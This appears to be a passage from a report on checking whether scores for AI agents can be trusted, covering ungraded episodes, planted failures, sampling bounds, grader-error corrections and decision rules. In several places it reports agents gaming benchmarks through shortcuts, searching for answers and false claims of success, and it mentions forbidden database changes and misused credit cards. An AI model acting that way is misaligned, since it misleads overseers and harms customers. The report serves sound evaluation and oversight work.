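| Miles per disengagement | How safely a car drives | Miles between reportable takeovers | Inverted | Too favourable when drivers wait | Compare with crashes on the same roads |
| Federal crash reports | Number of crashes | Crashes above a threshold that moved | Redefined | Too favourable | Count only crashes reportable under both rules |
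| HAL Generalist's accuracy | Share of tasks the agent did | Passes, with ungraded episodes as failures | Mis-specified | Too harsh | Report the graded fraction |
| Tau2-bench airline scores | The old measure under newer code | Verdicts under changed criteria | Redefined | Either way | List every verdict that changed |
| Fin's resolution rate | Share of customers whose problem Fin solved | Answers after which the customer asked for nothing more | Mis-specified, then redefined | Probably too favourable | Ask some silent customers, and show both definitions for one month |
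| Amazon's account of the December outage | Whether the agent failed | Harm that only an AI tool could have done | Disputed | Too favourable under a broader rule | Count the outage under each rule |

The cases differ most in whether better records existed. HAL had stored every conversation, so an outsider could grade the missing half. SWE-bench had tests, and Google could examine its model's solutions. A company that uses Fin has the conversations but usually doesn't know whether a silent customer's problem went away, so it has to ask the customer. No record shows what would have happened if the self-driving cars' test drivers had not taken over, or what an engineer with Kiro's permissions would have done in its place. In these last two cases, checks can show that the number has several possible interpretations, but choosing between them takes an experiment.

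### Scripted agents with known scores

A null agent, such as one that ends every conversation immediately, takes a few lines of code and needs no language model of its own. If it scores above zero, the grader is passing episodes in which the agent did nothing, as tau-bench does with 38% of its airline tasks. That isn't always a fault, because doing nothing is sometimes right, but readers need the null agent's score to interpret other agents' scores.

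An always-failing agent acts, but always wrongly. It might refund the wrong order every time and then tell the customer that all is well. Every episode it passes is a false pass. The write check in Im's customer-service study would pass this agent on every task that calls for a change to the database. Its outcome consistency would be a perfect 1, so that measure can mislead when read alone.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers also recommends an "oracle solver", a script that carries out the known correct solution and should pass every task. Such a check would have exposed HAL's missing grades. A script that made the right changes and then finished the way the Generalist did would have scored far below 100%, because the grader often would not have run.

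Evaluators should also compare the systems under test with one that always gives the same answer. *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes a way to grade the maturity of AI agents, cites an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks. On one of them, a baseline that always gave the positive answer ranked above several models.

Scripts like these test only the extremes, so a grader can score them all correctly and still misjudge a plausible half-finished job. They also won't find a shortcut that nobody thought to script. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, without completing any of them. To find such shortcuts, developers can tell a capable agent to get the highest score it can by any means, then review what it did.

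### Planting known failures

Planting failures tests the whole path from an event to the dashboard. An engineer takes 50 episodes that specialists have judged sound and breaks each in a known way. In some, the agent refunds the wrong amount or cancels an order against the policy. In others, the log stops halfway. The engineer feeds the episodes into the normal stream and counts how many the dashboard records as failures. The test uses a copy of the database so that no real money moves. The food-ordering company's automatic check would have recorded almost none of the planted failures, even if its judge had detected them all.

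The result also gives a rough estimate of the real number of failures. If the dashboard counts 20 of the 50 planted failures, it catches about 40%. A month with 60 reported failures then probably had about 150 real ones, assuming no false alarms. With only 50 planted failures, anything from about 110 to 230 would be consistent with the result.

The engineer should plant sound episodes too. Otherwise a grader that fails everything looks perfect, as the smaller model in the simulated support desk nearly did. Sound episodes also test safeguards. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the safeguard received only the first 800 characters of each message, and 59.4% of the database results in retail conversations were longer. A few legitimate orders with long records might have exposed the problem before the experiment began.

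The estimate of 150 is reliable only to the extent that the planted failures resemble real ones. People plant the failures they can imagine, which are often the ones they designed the grader to catch. Real failures are probably harder to spot, so the true total is more likely to be above 150 than below it. Failures taken from past complaints are better to plant than invented ones.

### What to publish beside the score

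The graded fraction takes one division to compute. Liu suggests that HAL's table could have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", which would have stopped most readers from concluding anything about general-purpose agents. A company should also report the fraction separately for each agent and type of request, because a high overall fraction can hide a group that the grader mostly skips.

A high graded fraction doesn't mean the grades are right. The LLM judge in the customer-service study returned a verdict on every episode but missed 92% of the failures.

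A similar check works for costs. Software can divide the total of all logged entries by the total of only the outermost ones and print the ratio. A ratio of exactly two, as in many of HAL's runs, is an obvious sign of double counting.

Few benchmark papers publish enough for readers to run such checks themselves. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe matters such as the harness, costs and failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four on older benchmarks with fixed questions. None of the eight disclosed the cost of its model calls. Ghaderi did the scoring alone in one pass, and points out that disclosure doesn't make a result trustworthy.

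Reading the logs can reveal what a score leaves out. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues give several reasons to read them: shortcuts can distort a score, good results may not carry over to real work, and an agent that passes may have taken a dangerous action.

A log is useful evidence only if it shows who did what. Liu proposes labelling every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's, and having the grader replay the answer key in a separate copy of the environment. Developers can easily add the label while the software is recording. Without it, someone has to reconstruct afterwards what the grader did, as Liu did for HAL.

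The label matters outside benchmarks too. When an agent works with an engineer's permissions, the log should distinguish its commands from the engineer's. That would show which of them deleted an environment, though people could still disagree about whose error it was.

### When the grader or the rule changes

Every score should come with the versions of the grading code and task data. For an LLM judge, that includes the model, the prompt and any policy document, since adding the policy to the stronger judge raised the failure rate from 43% to 85%. After a regrade, the developers should publish the old and new verdicts for each task. Liu would also make the regrading program stop when too many replayed actions return something different from the recording. This limit would have halted the telecom regrade, in which every action with the customer's tools failed. A volunteer has written an optional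 limit of this kind for tau2-bench, but the maintainers had not adopted it by early November.

Naming the version doesn't fix the grader, and it doesn't reach people who have already copied the score. Liu suggests including a machine-readable list of known errors in the archive, so that anyone who gets the data also gets the list.

When the definition of failure changes, the company can apply both definitions to the same episodes for a few months. This is what the refund agent's dashboard would have looked like:

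| Month | Old rule (crashes count as successes) | New rule (crashes count as failures) | What the dashboard showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 26% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 34% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 34% | 34% |

The dashboard's jump of 30 points in the third month splits into two parts:

new rate in month 3 − old rate in month 2 = (new − old, both in month 3) + (month 3 − month 2, both by the old rule)

Here that is 30 + 0, so the whole jump comes from the definition. The new-rule column also shows the real deterioration, which happened a month earlier.

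Comparing a metric's old and new definitions requires keeping the old code running and storing the raw events. If the company never recorded crashes, it can't apply a new definition that counts them to past months. The two definitions can also share a flaw. Both of Fin's resolution rates count a silent customer as a success, so comparing them can't show whether silent customers were helped.

The same method can show whether a measuring tool affects the agent's performance. Im added software around the agent to record its actions and apply safeguards, then ran the 50 airline tasks with and without this software, keeping the safeguards turned off. The average score was 0.36 in both cases. Seven tasks succeeded only with the software and seven only without it, as one would expect from chance. With only 50 tasks, the comparison could still have missed a modest effect.

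### An outsider with the raw records

Liu's audit of two leaderboards took only a few days. An outsider who recalculates a score from the raw records should write new code, because rerunning the published code repeats its mistakes. A second, independently written program guards against the auditor's own errors, though an auditor can also start from a wrong rule, as Liu did when misclassifying episodes.

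For a private dashboard, most of the work is in arranging access and removing customers' personal details. A client of Fin can export a month of conversations and recount them without any special arrangement. A prospective buyer can't, but could ask the vendor to let an auditor draw the sample, because a vendor that selects the conversations itself can control the result.

An outsider can't recover information that nobody recorded. The audit also takes little work only when the operator has published a lot, so errors tend to be easiest to find in the most open organisations.

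### How many passes should someone read?

Suppose a reviewer reads n randomly chosen episodes that the grader passed and finds no failures. If a share p of all the passes are really failures, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A reviewer who reads 100 of the refund agent's 740 passes and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the hidden failure rate is below about 3%, or 22 episodes. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 episodes with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the reviewer finds one failure, and to about 6.3/n if the reviewer finds two.

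Large errors show up much sooner. About 42% of the episodes that the customer-service judge passed were failures. A random sample of six passes would have had a 96% chance of including at least one failure, and a sample of ten would have included about four on average. A team could have learned in an afternoon that its measured failure rate of 5% was far too low.

Rare failures are harder to find. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of the airline episodes, so reading 14 random episodes would probably have revealed one. In retail the rate was 0.8%, and a reviewer would have to read about 360 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one. For rare but serious failures, it is better to search the database for suspicious changes and read those episodes first, but the 3/n formula does not apply to episodes chosen this way.

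The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer catches only 60% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.6n), or 5% for 100 episodes. The bound further assumes that the episodes are independent, but Im's 2,160 episodes are 24 attempts at each of 90 tasks. Reading 24 attempts at one task would reveal much less than reading one attempt at each of 24 tasks.

### Can the reviewers be wrong?

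Im's blind, independent labelling is a good model. The two annotators also didn't know which agent had produced each episode, and they wrote down a reason for each label they later settled together. This work is slow, and the annotators disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of the 120 episodes. By comparison, running and judging all 2,160 episodes cost about $88.

High agreement between people and a grader is encouraging but not conclusive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that they may agree because they make the same mistakes, because the examples are unclear, or because the answer key tests for the wrong thing. A reviewer who reads only the transcript may accept the same false claim of success as the grader. Checking the customer's account as well would show that the claim is false.

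Reviewers can also agree perfectly on how to label conversations that are unrealistic. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study in which agents' success rates on tau-bench retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Labelling more simulated conversations would not have revealed these differences, but a few dozen conversations with real customers might have.

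### Correcting the rate for the grader's mistakes

With enough labels, an analyst can estimate how often the grader errs and correct the reported rate. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of real successes it passes. If the true failure rate is π, then

observed rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

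π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Based on the human labels, the customer-service judge has a sensitivity of 7.6% and a specificity of 96.8%, and it flagged 5.1% of the labelled episodes after weighting. Correcting the flagged rate for the judge's errors gives 0.019 / 0.044, or about 43%, which matches the human verdict. This match doesn't show that the correction works, because every figure in the calculation comes from the same 120 labelled episodes.

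A better test is to apply the error rates from the labelled episodes to the share of all 2,160 episodes that each grader flagged.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Divisor | Flagged in all episodes | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 7.6% | 96.8% | 0.044 | 4.4% | 27% |
| Write check | 50.0% | 96.7% | 0.467 | about 23% | about 42% |
| Database scoring | 83.8% | 80.3% | 0.641 | 46.6% | 42% |

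The write check and database scoring start from very different failure rates but produce nearly the same estimate, which is close to the human figure. The judge's estimate is 16 points from the human figure because the judge flagged 4.4% of all episodes instead of 5.1%. Dividing by 0.044 multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 23, compared with about 1.6 when dividing by 0.641.

Errors in the specificity distort the corrected failure rate even more. With an observed rate of 5.1%, a specificity of 95% would give a corrected rate of about 4%, and a specificity of 98% would give 55%. People had labelled only 68 of the 120 episodes as successes, so the difference between 95% and 98% is about two episodes before weighting. A specificity below 94.9% would make the corrected rate negative.

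The divisor is therefore worth calculating before anyone relies on a grader. If the grader flags failures and successes equally often, the divisor is zero and the formula has no answer. When it is close to zero, the analyst should ignore the grader and report the failure rate among the human labels, with its margin of error. When it is larger, the correction lets a company combine a few hundred expensive human labels with many thousands of cheap grader verdicts.

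The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same after the labelling. A new agent that describes its work more confidently may get more failures past an LLM judge, which lowers the judge's sensitivity even though the judge itself hasn't changed. The company needs some new labels whenever the agent, the grader or the mix of requests changes.

### Write the decision rule first

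Whether a check is worth doing depends on what the overseer will use the number to decide. Suppose the refund company writes down, before looking at the results, that staff will stop reviewing refunds if the agent fails less than 10% of the time. The agent has 60 flagged failures in 1,000 episodes, 200 of which are ungraded. Its failure rate is 6% if the company counts the ungraded episodes as successes, 7.5% if it excludes them, and 26% if it counts them as failures. The first two rates would end the reviews and the third would keep them, so the company can't decide yet.

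If the limit were 30%, the reviews would end under all three treatments, and if it were 5%, they would continue under all three. In either case, grading the other 200 episodes would not change the decision.

With the limit at 10%, the company can work out how much checking it needs. The total reaches 100 failures if 40 of the 200 ungraded episodes, or 20%, failed. If specialists grade 15 of them at random and find no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 18%, just below that threshold. But 40 false passes among the 740 passed episodes would also bring the total to 100. To rule that out at the same confidence level, reviewers would have to read about 55 randomly chosen passes without finding a failure, even if every ungraded episode succeeded. Since both groups could contain failures, a careful company would read more of each.

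The same test applies to choices between agents. An airline might decide to use a general-purpose agent unless it is more than five points worse than a specialised one. Based on HAL's published scores, the airline would reject the Generalist, but it would still consider it if the ungraded episodes were dropped or graded. An airline that knew this would have asked for the missing grades before choosing.

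Someone who dislikes a decision can nearly always invent a definition of failure that reverses it. The overseer should therefore list the acceptable definitions, with a reason for each, before seeing the results, and people affected by the outcome should help write the list. It should include a definition that counts ungraded episodes as failures, because crashes often leave episodes ungraded. If the company wants to know how many customers didn't get their money, the list should exclude any definition that counts only failures that led to a lawsuit.

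When two acceptable definitions support opposite decisions, the company can collect the missing evidence or take a smaller step that is easy to reverse. For example, it could spend a month reviewing only a random sample of refunds under $20.

### What current guidance recommends

Zhu and colleagues' checklist, the most specific guidance for benchmark developers, covers task validity, outcome validity and what the developers report. Its practical items include clearing old data between tasks, keeping answers away from the agent and looking for strange patterns in trial runs. For example, an easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and agents that succeed only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut. Developers who use LLM judges are also expected to provide evidence of the judges' accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people.

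The checklist's creators applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, flaws in the grading of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

In October 2026, a Princeton group that includes members of the HAL team released the survey *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*. As Liu describes it, the survey recommends version control for every component of a benchmark and calls harnesses and automatic graders "new surfaces for scrutiny". It also warns that when many people adopt one evaluation framework, its default metrics gain a lot of influence. One example of shared infrastructure it cites is HAL's standardised cost reporting, the column that counted some calls twice. Standard software makes scores easier to compare, but it spreads any mistake to everyone who uses it. According to Liu, the survey's recommendations don't cover the graded fraction or labels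 for who produced each action.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as a preliminary draft of voluntary guidance. It covers how to define objectives, choose and run benchmarks, and analyse and report the results. Researchers at Princeton University submitted their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) on 31 March, the last day for comments. The comment draws on their work on agent reliability.

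*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft. It tells evaluators to establish why they are testing and define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. It says that comparisons between models should use the same scoring criteria and graders, even if each model needs different prompts, and that evaluators should check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide also warns that automation can steer evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, and this warning applies to the submit rate.

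Agents are outside the guide's main scope. It says many of its practices apply to them, and refers readers to NIST, METR, Zhu and colleagues, and Rabanser and colleagues for guidance on what those practices don't cover. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so an overseer who follows it will have a better-documented score but must still work out whether the score supports the decision.

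NIST (2026) took comments from August to October on a draft, AI 200-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft offers organisations a four-stage method for building tests around their own objectives, including tests of agents. That would suit the refund company better than a public benchmark. In AI 800-3, NIST applies statistical models to results from 22 language models and finds that these statistical models often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better error bars help with small samples, but they would not have helped with the Generalist's score, because more episodes would have gone ungraded in the same way.

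### Do the checks work in practice?

The clearest measured benefit comes from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist during the benchmark's development and report that this reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. The effect is large, but it comes from one benchmark and was reported by the people who wrote the checklist.

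Reading logs has also revealed problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) used language models to help inspect its logs and found agents that searched the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and others that misused credit cards while booking flights. Log analysis also led HAL to withdraw the airline harness whose examples included test tasks.

In Im's study, the detailed records showed that the safeguards were rejecting valid requests because text was being cut off too early. Im later found the same kind of fault in the program that prepared episodes for the human reviewers, and fixed it before they started. Otherwise, the reviewers might have judged episodes without seeing the evidence, and the labels used to check every other grader would have been wrong.

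These examples show that the checks find errors, but there is much less evidence that finding errors leads to better decisions. The HAL team, for example, confirmed Liu's findings but had not corrected the scores by early November. Nobody seems to have tested whether overseers who run such checks choose better agents or set more suitable levels of supervision than overseers who don't.

### "The trend is enough"

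Many managers would accept that their failure rate is wrong but argue that it still shows whether things are getting better. The formula for the observed rate shows when they are right. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity don't change, then

change in observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in true rate

A real 10-point fall in the failure rate appears as a 6.4-point fall with database scoring, which is good enough for most purposes, but as a 0.4-point fall with the LLM judge. If a company cut its agent's failure rate from 43% to 22%, it would need nearly 8,000 episodes from before the improvement and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with this judge. With accurate grades, it would need about 75 from each period.

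The argument fails when the grader's errors change along with the agent. Suppose real failures rise from 20% to 30%, while the share the grader catches falls from 50% to 30% because the new agent sounds more confident. If the grader never flags a success as a failure, the reported rate falls from 10% to 9%. The refund agent's crashes and the self-driving companies' patient test drivers had the same effect.

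A trend is probably sound if the share of hidden failures among the passes stays about the same. A manager can check this by having someone read the same number of random passes every month. Reading 50 a month would reveal a jump from 5% to 25% but not a rise from 5% to 8%.

### "Validation never ends"

Another objection is that every check depends on something else that needs checking. Human labels need a second reader, the second reader needs clear instructions, and the instructions may describe the wrong property. Salaudeen and colleagues agree that validation is iterative and that no single checklist can complete it. People have used intelligence tests for more than a century and are still trying to improve their validity.

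An overseer only has to validate a metric for the claims it is used to support, and some claims need more evidence than others. The claim that an agent left the database in the right state on 43% of these tasks needs little evidence beyond a working grader, but it takes far more to show that the agent is ready to handle refunds alone. If that evidence is missing, the 43% result may still be useful.

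The decision rule also lets the refund company stop checking once no doubt on its list could plausibly move the failure rate across 10%. The company should start again when the agent, the grader, the customers or the incentives change. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) likewise treats maintenance as part of evaluation, along with checking that results support the claims people base on them.

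Stopping is still risky, because the list contains only the doubts somebody thought of. Nobody at HAL had asked whether the grader ran at all. A company can limit the potential damage by continuing to read a few random episodes after the decision, including some that look ordinary.
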